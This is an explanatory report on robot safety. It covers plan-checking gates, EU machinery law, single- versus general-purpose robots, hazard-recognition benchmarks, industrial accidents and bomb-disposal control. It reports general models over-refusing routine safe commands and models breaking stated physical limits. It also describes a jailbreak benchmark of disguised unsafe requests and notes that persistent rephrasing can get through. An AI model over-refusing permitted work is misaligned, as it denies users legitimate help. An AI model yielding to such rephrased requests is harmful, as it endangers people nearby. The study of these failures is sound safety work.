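Obi and colleagues tested the accept-or-reject decision on a benchmark of 230 safe, unsafe and ambiguous commands. They compared SafeGate with two general models that had custom prompts, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check a robot's plans against rules. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used the language model GPT-4o.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
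|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate was the only system that accepted nearly all the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. The two general models blocked unsafe commands just as well, but they also blocked routine requests, such as fetching a towel from a shelf. Both models are now old, and a current one might need less help telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

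A score of zero on 100 unsafe commands is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The team wrote both the hazard templates and the benchmark, so the benchmark may have been easier for SafeGate than commands written by outsiders.

SafeGate's results on ambiguous commands were much weaker. Obi and colleagues labeled all 46 of these commands as needing a request for more information, but SafeGate made that request for only about 13. They suggest that it could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but acknowledge that this part needs more work. GPT-4o alone requested more information for about 42 of the ambiguous commands, but also for nearly half of the safe ones.

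The team then gave the systems 30 hazardous commands in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. But because every command was hazardous, a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score.

There is very little evidence about the task contract. The benchmark ended at the decision to accept or reject, and SafeGate blocked every simulated command before a contract could run. The team tried contracts on a physical robot and found them useful, but reported no numbers.

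SafeGate also departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the language model fails to detect a hazard, none of the first five rules applies and the sixth accepts the command. The rules are predictable, but they can act only on what the model detects.

### Whether the checks should be separate from the model

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on foundation models need safety modules outside those models if they are to work in the open world. A foundation model is a large neural network that learns from very broad data and can serve many purposes.

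Training the main model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour, but provides nothing to stop the robot when that training fails. Some failures are likely because catastrophes are rare and hardly appear in the training data. A motion filter can prevent a collision, but it can't detect that a soft toy shouldn't be put on a hot stove. Checking the robot's plan can catch that mistake, though it can't guarantee that the arm won't hit someone while carrying out the plan.

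Kim and colleagues propose two gates. A decision gate screens the robot's plans, and an action gate blocks or alters its movements. Separate monitors track the robot's perception, plans and actions, and send warnings to the gates. No command should be able to reach the motors without passing through the gates. Keeping the gates and monitors outside the main model lets other people audit them and lets engineers update one module without retraining the rest.

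Two gates working together could also avoid an abrupt halt like SafeGate's. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule about hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the action gate widens the gap between the robot and the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slows the robot down and sends it to a counter space farther away. The decision gate intervenes only if the robot can't keep that distance. This seems better than freezing, but the example is hypothetical.

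The problem with a decision gate is the amount of knowledge it needs. To flag the toy on the stove, it needs facts about toys, stoves and fire, and the list of such facts is endless. A gate that can judge any instruction may need knowledge as broad as that of the model it guards, which in practice probably means a second foundation model. Kim and colleagues concede that the two models may share training data and design choices, and so fail on the same cases. They add that a large model may be slow, in which case the action gate would have to keep the robot cautious while it waits for an answer.

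Shared failures could remove most of the gate's benefit. Suppose the main model obeys 1 in 100 dangerous commands. If the gate independently misses 1 in 100, then 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if the gate misses half of the dangerous commands that the main model obeys, 1 in 200 gets past both, half as many as with no gate.

The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because a gate has an easier job than a planner. It only has to approve, refuse or ask, and an unnecessary refusal before the task starts is usually just annoying. A gate also needs broad knowledge only if the robot accepts broad tasks. If a robot has 12 permitted chores, a short program can refuse everything else without any information about stoves. A separate gate is still worth having on a robot that takes any instruction, but the gate's makers should test whether it fails on different commands from the main model.

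### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Product safety law already makes manufacturers think about what a machine is for. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Webinar*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE.

The Regulation defines intended use as use that follows the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". With a bread slicer, slicing a loaf is the intended use, and pushing the last piece towards the blade with a finger is foreseeable misuse.

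The manufacturer has to assess the risks of both. It must design hazards out where it can, add protective measures against those that remain, and use warnings only for the rest. For example, if a guard would keep fingers out of the machine, a warning in the manual is not enough. The manufacturer must also build the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

Both ideas are hard to apply to a robot that a company sells for any household task. If the manual says the robot can do anything, every task is an intended use and the manufacturer can never finish the assessment. If the manual lists 20 chores and leaves out cutting food, the manufacturer still has to consider knives, because an owner who sees that the robot has two hands will predictably ask it to chop an onion. Listing fewer tasks in the manual therefore hardly shortens the assessment, but building the robot to reliably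 refuse unlisted tasks does. The law gives manufacturers a reason to restrict tasks without requiring them to make single-purpose robots.

It is also unclear how well the Machinery Regulation fits such a robot. It defines machinery partly as linked parts joined together "for a specific application", which its preamble describes as the well-defined operations for which the product is designed. The wording leaves open how specific an application must be, so a robot with many applications might fall outside the definition, though that would be an odd result. The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The preamble's example is a washing machine with Wi-Fi, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that does the laundry would also count. The Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, which would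 include a bomb disposal robot built for the police.

Before the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly to some robots covered by machinery law. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the European Commission must now write such requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* gives the deadline as August 2028 and objects that manufacturers will face no equivalent rules on AI in the meantime.

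That objection is mostly fair, but the Machinery Regulation has some rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data about safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data is kept for a year. These records exist only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so an injured worker may never see them.

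The control systems of these machines must also not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This legally limits task scope, but the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen presumably qualifies, while one whose model never changes after it leaves the factory might not. The manufacturer also has a good deal of freedom in defining the task. Defining it as "slicing bread" would bar the robot from carrying the knife to another room, but defining it as "housework" would exclude very little.

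## Whether a single-purpose robot is safer than a general-purpose one

A manufacturer that defines its robot's task as "slicing bread" has far less to test than one that defines it as "housework". Many people would also expect the bread robot to be safer, and they are partly right that it has fewer ways to cause harm, that testers can cover its small number of situations more fully, and that it cannot misuse a skill it doesn't have. But a single-purpose robot is safer only if it does its own task at least as safely as a general-purpose one would, which isn't always the case.

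### Fewer tasks, fewer ways to cause harm

The harm to expect from a robot in a year is a sum over its tasks:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i n_i\, p_i\, s_i$$

Here $n_i$ is how often the robot does task $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt injures someone, and $s_i$ is how bad the injury would be. Removing a task removes one term, and since no term is negative, the total cannot rise as long as the other terms stay the same.

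A robot's safety depends less on how many tasks it does than on which ones. A robot that folds towels, sorts socks and waters plants is less dangerous than one that only fells trees. Counting tasks also ignores the risk to people who take over the tasks a robot stops doing, such as an owner who might fall off a ladder while clearing the gutters.

Narrowing what a robot learns can also raise $p_i$ for the tasks that remain. For example, a robot that has never learned what an oven is may leave a tea towel on one.

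### Fewer situations to test

Suppose a company wants to show that its robot fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials would be $0.999^n$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

About 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a robot's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 trials. At five minutes a trial, one robot could finish 3,000 trials in ten or eleven days of continuous work.

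Testing a robot on 1,000 unrelated tasks would take about 3 million trials, or more than 28 years for one robot. That estimate is somewhat low, because if every task really failed slightly more often than 0.1 per cent, about 50 of the 1,000 would still pass by luck. Keeping the chance of wrongly passing even one task down to 5 per cent would take about 9,900 trials per task, rather than 3,000.

Industrial practice also favours narrow robots. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, in *1.1.3 Practical guidance*, describe checking a robot's protective measures as slow manual work that covers a single application, and say that engineers must assess every variation in how people may use the robot. Some tests are also too dangerous to run ethically, such as handing a toddler 3,000 hot drinks. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect the makers of general-purpose robots to rely heavily on simulations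 and written tests, supported by a limited number of physical trials.

An objection is that a robot's tasks are related, so a robot that has put a mug on a shelf 3,000 times has also produced some evidence about how well it handles bowls. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are all combinations of 50 skills, such as grasping and pouring, with five skills in each task. For a task to fail less than 0.1 per cent of the time, each skill should fail less than 0.02 per cent of the time, and showing this takes about 15,000 trials per skill. The total is 750,000 trials, a quarter of the original figure.

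Testing skills separately saves work when the risk is a dropped plate or a collision, but it assumes that a skill is equally safe whatever the robot applies it to. A robot that is excellent at carrying things and handing them over could still hand a toddler a battery, and no amount of testing the two skills separately would reveal that risk.

A company could instead test the robot on 3,000 chores drawn at random from its normal workload. If the robot completes them all, its average failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if it always failed at one chore in every 10,000, possibly the one with the battery, it would still have a 74 per cent chance of passing the test.

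Testing favours narrow robots less strongly than the figure of 3 million suggests. If a household bought 1,000 single-purpose robots, their makers would still have to run 3 million trials in total. A narrow design reduces the number of tasks that each maker has to test. It also gives the maker a complete list of those tasks, which nobody can write for a robot that takes open-ended instructions.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is also far too high for serious injuries. At that rate, a robot that did 20 chores a day would injure someone about every 50 days. Showing by trials alone that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials, even for one task. Makers of single-purpose machines therefore rely on guards and on calculated failure rates for parts. The better reason to think that narrow robots are easier to make safe is probably that engineers can work out most of the ways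 a machine such as a bread slicer could hurt someone before they build it.

### No skill, no misuse

The case for single-purpose robots is strongest when people want to cause harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that the more skills a robot has, the more opportunities there are for attack. Some users will only test whether the robot obeys a slightly unsafe request, while others may try to turn it into a weapon. A bread slicer doesn't take instructions, so users can't persuade it to do something unsafe.

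General-purpose robots have become much harder to trick. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls several types of robot, and released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test made up of disguised unsafe requests. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the language model that supervises the robot's decisions resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives the figures as 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for 1,500 requests.

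On either set of figures, about 7 to 18 of the 1,500 requests still worked. That is a good result against someone who tries once, but a person who keeps rephrasing a request may find a version that works and share it.

The third premise is true of the skills a robot lacks, but it doesn't cover harmful uses of the skills it has. Sinha and colleagues mention a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. The robot vacuum needed no new skill to do this, since it already drove around the home with a camera. A bomb disposal robot that can carry a bomb away from people can also carry one towards them.

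### Hazards that depend on context

Sinha and colleagues make the main argument against limiting a robot's knowledge. Limits on motion keep a robot out of certain physical states, such as an arm moving too fast near a person's head, and engineers can often prove that a controller stays within those limits.

Other hazards depend on what things are and who is nearby. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, or leave a blanket on a space heater. The arm makes almost the same movement when it hands the blueberry to an adult, so its position and speed don't reveal the danger. Sinha and colleagues think nobody can list all such rules.

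They also observe that such mistakes tend to take longer to cause harm. A collision hurts someone immediately, but a blanket left on a heater might catch fire an hour later, when the robot is in another room and an emergency stop would be no use. To avoid the fire, the robot or its designer needs to know in advance that a heater can set a blanket alight.

This is a good argument for giving broad knowledge to robots that handle food near children, but it doesn't apply to every machine. A dishwasher doesn't need to know about toddlers, because its door keeps them away from the hot water. A robot that only serves snacks also has a single task, but it needs to know about allergies, choking and spoiled food. How much a robot has to know depends on how many kinds of people and objects its task involves, so the number of tasks it is designed for is a poor guide.

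Sinha and colleagues note that a robot without a sense of smell can't tell that milk is spoiled before serving it, even if its software contains a lot of information about milk.

### How well models recognise danger

If broad knowledge is supposed to protect people, general models should be good at spotting physical danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. They based 319 written scenes on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The models had to pick the most likely injury from a list and judge its severity, then reassess both as if a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, had been taken.

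The models also had to obey the limits of a particular robot body. Under a typical instruction, each arm could lift 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg needed both arms, and anything heavier was off limits. The model then received a picture and had to point to objects the robot could handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counted as a violation.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the most likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct, the average of three leading models |
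| Judging whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct, the average of the same three |
| Judging whether an action was safe | 74% correct for the best model |
| Judging the severity of injury after the action | 66% correct for the best model |
| Obeying a stated physical limit | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were less accurate at recognising risks in short videos than in text. Accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds, which might be accurate enough when a child is reaching towards a stove but not when a pan is falling.

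These results suggest that general models are good at recalling facts about injuries but much worse at applying them to an action, which matters more for a robot. Smaller models, which are easier to run on the robot itself, generally did even worse.

The weakness with physical limits seems fixable, however. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples, in which it had to list every object and check each one against the limit. It then had fewer violations than any of the leading models, with no significant loss of accuracy at pointing. Sinha and colleagues worry that training a robot to be safe at specific tasks could erode its general abilities, but that apparently didn't happen in this one case.

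All the models in the study are now more than a year old. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks its own reasoning while the robot moves, and that this raised the rate at which robots completed tasks safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many attempts are still unsafe, but the improvement suggests that robots are beginning to use the knowledge in their models to move more safely.

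### The death in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, killing him. The robot's only job was to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. According to the BBC's *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea*, which cited the Yonhap news agency, the arm had misidentified him as a box. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor because problems with the sensor had delayed a test run by two days. The technology site TechInformed reports that the robot needed testing because the plant had changed its workflow to make the robot more efficient.

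Police gave a different explanation. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, one official says it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine was not very sophisticated. Security video indicated the man had approached the robot carrying a box, which probably triggered it. According to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), police thought human error was the more likely cause but were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed.

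According to the police, the robot's sensor correctly detected a box, but nothing in the system registered the person holding it. The death plausibly happened because the system could detect too little, and a robot that could recognise people might have stopped. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a Google DeepMind model from July 2026 that stops a robot when someone comes close and lets it resume only when the space is empty.

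But the only information the robot in Goseong lacked was that someone was within reach. A light curtain could have detected the person, and locking off the power might have made detection unnecessary. The case shows that a narrow task doesn't make a robot safe, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose robot would have been safer.

Injuries from robots with narrow tasks often happen when workers are doing jobs outside the robot's routine. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents in which robots injured workers in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent of them, and installation or preparation for another 11 per cent. The other 46 per cent happened while the robot was operating, but during abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without properly stopping the machine. In just over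 half of the accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body.

Lee and colleagues classed unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents. Some of that behaviour was surely careless, but a machine that is safe only if nobody reaches in to clear a jam depends on people's behaviour more than one would expect from its narrow task.

A single-purpose robot's safety also depends on its guards. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, a robotic packing arm in West Yorkshire crushed Andrew Tibbott to death in 2017 as he tried to clean a sensor. The production line had safety fencing and a system to cut the power if anyone stepped inside, but someone had deliberately disabled or bypassed such protections within weeks of the line's installation two years earlier.

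None of this shows that narrow robots injure people more often than general ones. Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still repeat narrow sequences of movements. Narrow robots would therefore account for most injuries even if they were safer. General-purpose robots have not yet worked among people long enough for a comparison.

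### Training on one task or on many

Researchers can test directly whether learning many tasks makes a robot better or worse at one of them. According to Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, the industry generally used to train a model on a single task repeatedly until the model could do it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute compared that approach with broader training.

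The team tested three kinds of policy, the network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The first learned a single task from scratch. The second, a general policy, learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of the team's own tasks. The third, a fine-tuned policy, started from the general one and was then trained further on a single task.

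The comparison was unusually careful. The people judging the physical robots did not know which policy was running, the policies ran in random order, and each started from the same arrangement of objects. Each policy made 50 attempts at each physical task and usually 200 at each simulated one. The team also repeated tests under changed conditions. The table gives results for 16 simulated tasks that were part of the general training.

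| Compared with the single-task policy | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | Better on 3 tasks, worse on 1 | Better on 10, worse on 1 |
| General policy without fine-tuning | Better on 3, worse on 4 | Better on 4, worse on 2 |

The remaining tasks showed no clear difference. On physical robots, the general policy never clearly beat the single-task one and was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the general policy's data, which may have worsened that policy's results.

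Broad training also made new tasks easier to learn. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy needed less than 30 per cent of the demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch. In a test where a physical robot had to set a breakfast table, the fine-tuned policy did better with 15 per cent of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them, and the single-task policy never completed the job.

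These results measure reliability, which is different from safety. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot did not move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. Those attempts count as failures, but a robot that stays still is unlikely to hurt anyone. A robot could also slice an apple perfectly while someone's fingers were 2 centimetres from the knife, and the attempt would count as a success.

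The success rates are also far below what safety requires. The team chose hard tasks, aiming for success about half the time. Even 50 attempts without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 6 per cent.

The results under changed conditions probably matter most for safety, because accidents with industrial robots cluster in unusual situations, where broad training had its clearest advantage. A policy trained on only one task may work in the laboratory and then fail when someone moves a lamp. But the policies that did best had been specialized before they ran. This supports broad training followed by a narrow job, which is different from letting a robot do anything its owner asks.

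### Success rates on different jobs

Apollo humanoid robots have done better at a factory task than at household jobs, which might seem to favour narrow robots. In November 2026, an Apollo 2 running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets out of bins at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time, Infobae reports. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July an Apollo robot running an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 44 per cent of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 40 per cent at a task with a ziplock bag.

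The jobs were different, and the factory robot ran a newer model that had received a few weeks of extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that giving a robot a single job doubles its success rate.

Task difficulty alone could explain the gap between the factory job and the ziplock bag. In the July tests, the same robot succeeded in 92 per cent of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of its attempts to screw one in, a difference just as large.

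The factory robot is also a poor example of a single-purpose machine, because Google DeepMind tested the same model on more than 200 laboratory tasks. But according to UA.News, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expected the last 4 per cent to be difficult.

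None of these figures measures how often people were nearly hurt. A fair comparison would run a narrow policy and a general policy on the same robot, doing the same jobs around people, and count near misses as well as successes.

### The cost of many machines

A household that uses only single-purpose robots needs one for every job. Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation* defends single-purpose robots, citing vacuum cleaners, washing machines and dishwashers as successful examples. The company sells industrial robot arms, so it has an interest in defending them, but its argument about reliability is sound. The paper compares a six-joint arm with a humanoid that has about 200 joints. If each joint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given week, the chance that at least one will fail that week is about 0.06 per cent for the arm and about 2 per cent for the humanoid.

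Most humanoids on sale have a few dozen joints, so the real gap is smaller. If 20 separate machines with six joints each replace one humanoid, they have 120 joints in total, more than most humanoids have, although a failure stops only one job. Someone has to clean and repair all 20, and Lee and colleagues found that many of the injuries happen during maintenance. People also have to move things between machines, such as a pan of hot soup that one robot has cooked and another will serve.

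Much of the company's case is really against the human shape, because a walking robot could fall on someone. A general-purpose robot with two arms on a heavy wheeled base can avoid that danger and still cook and fold laundry.

Single-purpose machines make most sense for jobs that are common, dangerous and easy to enclose, such as washing dishes in very hot water. Nobody is likely to build a machine just for picking up toys or changing a pillowcase, so the practical alternative to a general-purpose robot is usually a person doing the job by hand. That takes time, and for someone frail it may also be less safe than using the robot.

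### Broad understanding, narrow permission

One compromise is to build a robot that can recognise many things but is allowed to do very little. Suppose a hospital robot's only job is to bring patients their meals. Its software includes a general model that can recognise a peanut sauce, read an allergy label and notice a child in the corridor. The model can stop a delivery but cannot start any other task.

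If the model misses the peanuts, the robot does what an ordinary delivery robot would have done. If it detects peanuts that aren't there, the meal arrives late. The added knowledge should therefore make the robot safer overall, as long as stopping is harmless and the kitchen staff don't check the trays less carefully because they trust the robot to do it.

A separate task check or restricted access, rather than the general model, should keep the robot to its task. The models that Jindal and colleagues tested broke stated physical limits in more than a third of cases, so it would be unwise to rely on an instruction such as "only deliver meals."

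Gemini Robotics 2.5 also responds with a delay because it runs on remote servers, according to UA.News. A one-second delay hardly matters when the danger is a blanket on a heater, but it could be fatal for a man between a robot arm and a conveyor belt. For fast physical dangers, robots still need simple sensors and stops that work without the model.

The compromise also reduces testing and the number of machines. A robot with 12 permitted chores would need about 36,000 trials on the earlier calculation, even if nothing learned from one chore counted towards another. Its maker could release each chore once it passed, and the household would still need only one robot.

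Software can restrict a robot with broad understanding to a short list of permitted tasks. The main weakness of this design is that anyone who removes the restriction gets a general-purpose robot. For preventing ordinary accidents in a home or hospital, it looks safer than a robot that knows almost nothing or one that accepts any instruction. If the main worry is a hostile owner or a network break-in, a machine that physically cannot do the harmful thing is better.

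## How bomb disposal divides the work between operator and robot

A bomb disposal robot will always be physically able to cause harm, because its job is to reach explosives and use tools on them. Its safety therefore depends heavily on who controls it. For about fifty years, a trained operator has commanded almost every movement from a distance. Newer robots can walk, open doors and plan their own grips, so bomb squads now have to choose which parts of the work to give to the robot.

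### Five stages of a call

Suppose someone reports a suspicious bag on the back seat of a parked car. Police clear the street, and a bomb disposal team sets up round the corner. Practice differs between forces, but the call generally has five stages. One is to render the device safe, which means to stop it from working.

| Stage | What the operator does | What a remotely driven robot does |
|---|---|---|
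| Approach | Picks the route and drives | Carries cameras and tools to the car |
| Inspect | Chooses what to look at and interprets it | Sends back pictures and readings |
| Decide | Judges what the bag is and picks a plan | Nothing |
| Render safe | Positions the tool and gives the command | Moves and acts as commanded |
| Confirm | Checks the result and declares the task complete | Goes back for another look |

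The operator starts planning before the robot sets off, and any new picture can change the plan. The United Nations (2018), in its standards for improvised (homemade) bombs, asks her to consider the most dangerous, best and most likely outcomes. Ideally she also has a second plan ready in case the first fails. An incident commander runs the site, and work on the device normally starts only after a cordon is in place and people have left. After the operator declares the task complete, someone with advanced training has to check any remaining parts before the team hands them over for examination.

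The UN ranks bomb disposal methods by how close the operator must get to the device. She should use remote means, such as a robot, whenever possible. If that fails, she can place equipment by hand and retreat before using it. Working on the device by hand is a last resort, and only one person may be in the danger area during this work. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, sets a stricter principle that operators in humanitarian clearance should not neutralise devices by hand.

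### Wheelbarrow and its successors

In 1972 Peter Miller, a British Army lieutenant-colonel, designed the Wheelbarrow, a remotely controlled vehicle based on the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow. Bomb disposal teams in Northern Ireland had been walking up to devices and working on them by hand. Now they could send the vehicle and operate its tools from a distance.

The army lost more than 400 Wheelbarrow robots on operations. In some accounts, each loss counts as a life saved. This is probably an overestimate, since an operator may send a robot to a device she would not have approached herself. Even if only one loss in four saved a life, that is about 100 people.

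The army retired Wheelbarrow in 2019 and replaced it with the T7, a 300 kg machine from the American company L3Harris. In 2024 it ordered 50 of the smaller T4, which weighs just over 100 kg, climbs stairs and fits down the aisle of a plane. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024), the contract was worth £21 million, or £420,000 per robot, including three years of maintenance. The controls of both models let the operator feel what the arm is touching, which helps with jobs such as unzipping a bag. She can see and feel much more than Wheelbarrow's first drivers could, but she still directs the work.

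### Why operators have kept control

Homemade bombs have no standard design, and the United Nations treats every disposal task as unique. It warns that bomb-makers change their designs to get around countermeasures and watch disposal teams for patterns to exploit. A robot that always reacted the same way to a certain kind of object would give them an easy pattern to study. Human operators have habits too, but a colleague can warn them about a new trick the morning after someone finds it.

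Mistakes are also hard to undo. GICHD notes that any action that physically changes a device could set it off. Unlike a courier robot, which can back out of the wrong corridor, a robot that makes the wrong change to a bomb may not get a second attempt. This makes it hard to gather enough evidence to justify trusting a robot with the choice. Even thousands of successful trials would be weak evidence if the next device worked differently.

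The decision also depends on information that the robot's cameras can't supply. The UN's list of factors to consider includes the attacker's intentions and abilities, the likely target, the time available and any intelligence. A neighbour might tell the police that the car belongs to a plumber who always leaves his tool bag on the back seat, or that a stranger parked it and ran. The robot's pictures would be the same in both cases, but the operator would need a different plan for each. Software could also consider the neighbour's statement, but the operator can question him, notice that he is guessing and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

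These reasons apply less strongly to factory-made mines and shells, which come in known types. In a trial reported by the British government in April 2026, drones surveyed varied ground where staff had placed dozens of replica mines and munitions. Army operators then used AI tools to locate and identify the objects in the data. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, the team could also retrain its models rapidly to recognise new threats. The announcement gives no error rates, which matter because an operator who relies on the software may never check a spot where it missed a mine.

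### The case for giving the robot more to do

Remote control is slow. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, thought that more autonomy could dramatically cut the time bomb disposal takes, and might let one technician run several vehicles. Saving time is the better argument, because a technician running several robots may have two that need help at once, and one of them could be next to a bomb.

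In late 2024, after a fire at a German chemical plant, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas. Someone had to open a valve to let in a protective gas, although moving the valve might cause an explosion. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators more than 200 metres away drove a tracked robot to the valve and opened it with a tool made in the plant's workshop. Driving to the valve took about ten minutes, even though the distance was short, because the operators had to steer by camera through a dark building full of debris. They already knew where the reactor was, so a robot that could drive itself to a chosen point would have helped.

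The team owned sensors and software that could assist a driver, but left them behind because the equipment could not withstand the corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up over that distance in time. The radio that did reach the robot carried only basic video and commands. A drone meant to give the operators a second view had to abandon its indoor flight because its signal could not get through the building. Poor radio contact is one of the main reasons to want a robot that can do more by itself, but here it also ruled out the assistance. To avoid this, the robot would have to carry its own sealed computers and need only occasional instructions.

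Controlling every movement is also tiring. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a robot and rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire. The average was 61.7 under remote control and 32.9 when the robot did part of the job. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports that workload fell from 32.5 to 18.3 when 16 people supervised a robot arm instead of steering it with a joystick, and that they finished sooner. Neither task involved explosives, and an operator with less to do may pay less attention, as the studies of drivers found. But an operator who doesn't have to control each joint of an arm has more time to think about the bag.

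The strongest reason is that when a robot can't finish, the operator has to put on a heavy protective suit and approach the device alone. Sometimes there is no usable robot. *Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance* (2021) describes commercial clearance in Iraq, where robots were impractical because of rubble, their cost and a government ban on companies using explosives. Operators commonly placed their tools on devices by hand and then used the tools from a distance. A robot that could cross rubble without constant steering would remove part of that risk, but it would not be any cheaper.

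### The MIT experiment

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether a robot could take over some of the movement without slowing an expert down. They recruited 12 people for *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020). Six had expertise in bomb disposal, including three professional technicians. The other six had driven robots for MIT in a disaster-response competition.

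The robot had two arms with seven joints each and three-fingered hands. Operators worked from another room and could not see it directly. They used four control methods.

| Method | How the operator controlled the robot | What the operator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Moved a small replica of the arms, which the robot copied at once | Four camera views |
| Direct control with 3D | The same | Camera views and a 3D picture |
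| Setting goals | Placed virtual hands where the robot's hands should go, then approved the robot's planned motion | Camera views and a 3D picture |
| Assisted planning | Previewed each motion the robot proposed, then approved it or set a goal instead | Camera views and a 3D picture |

Operators had three tasks: to move a cylinder into a container, then to hold a box steady with one hand while pulling a cylinder out with the other, and finally to open a cabinet and press a button inside it. Each person completed every task twice with every method, for 24 runs per person and 288 in all.

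Assisted planning took about as long as direct control, with no significant difference, and was more accurate. The robot bumped into the target object less often than with any of the other three methods, and accidentally moved it less often than under either form of direct control. Operators in both groups reported a lower workload with assisted planning. Setting goals by hand was the slowest method. Adding the 3D picture to direct control slowed people down without a measurable gain in accuracy, probably because they had to adjust the view while their hands were on the replica.

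The bomb disposal experts were slower than the competition drivers at setting goals, but not significantly slower with assisted planning. The competition drivers had used the same software before, which probably explains their advantage. If so, the bomb disposal experts didn't need to learn the software in detail when the robot proposed the motions.

With only 12 people, the study could have missed a real difference in speed. The comparison also left out the switches and joysticks that most bomb technicians use, which move one joint at a time. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues chose the replica because joint-by-joint control becomes impractical with 14 joints. The robot had learned a model of each task beforehand, and the objects started in the same position every time, so its suggestions were more likely to be right than they would be inside a stranger's car.

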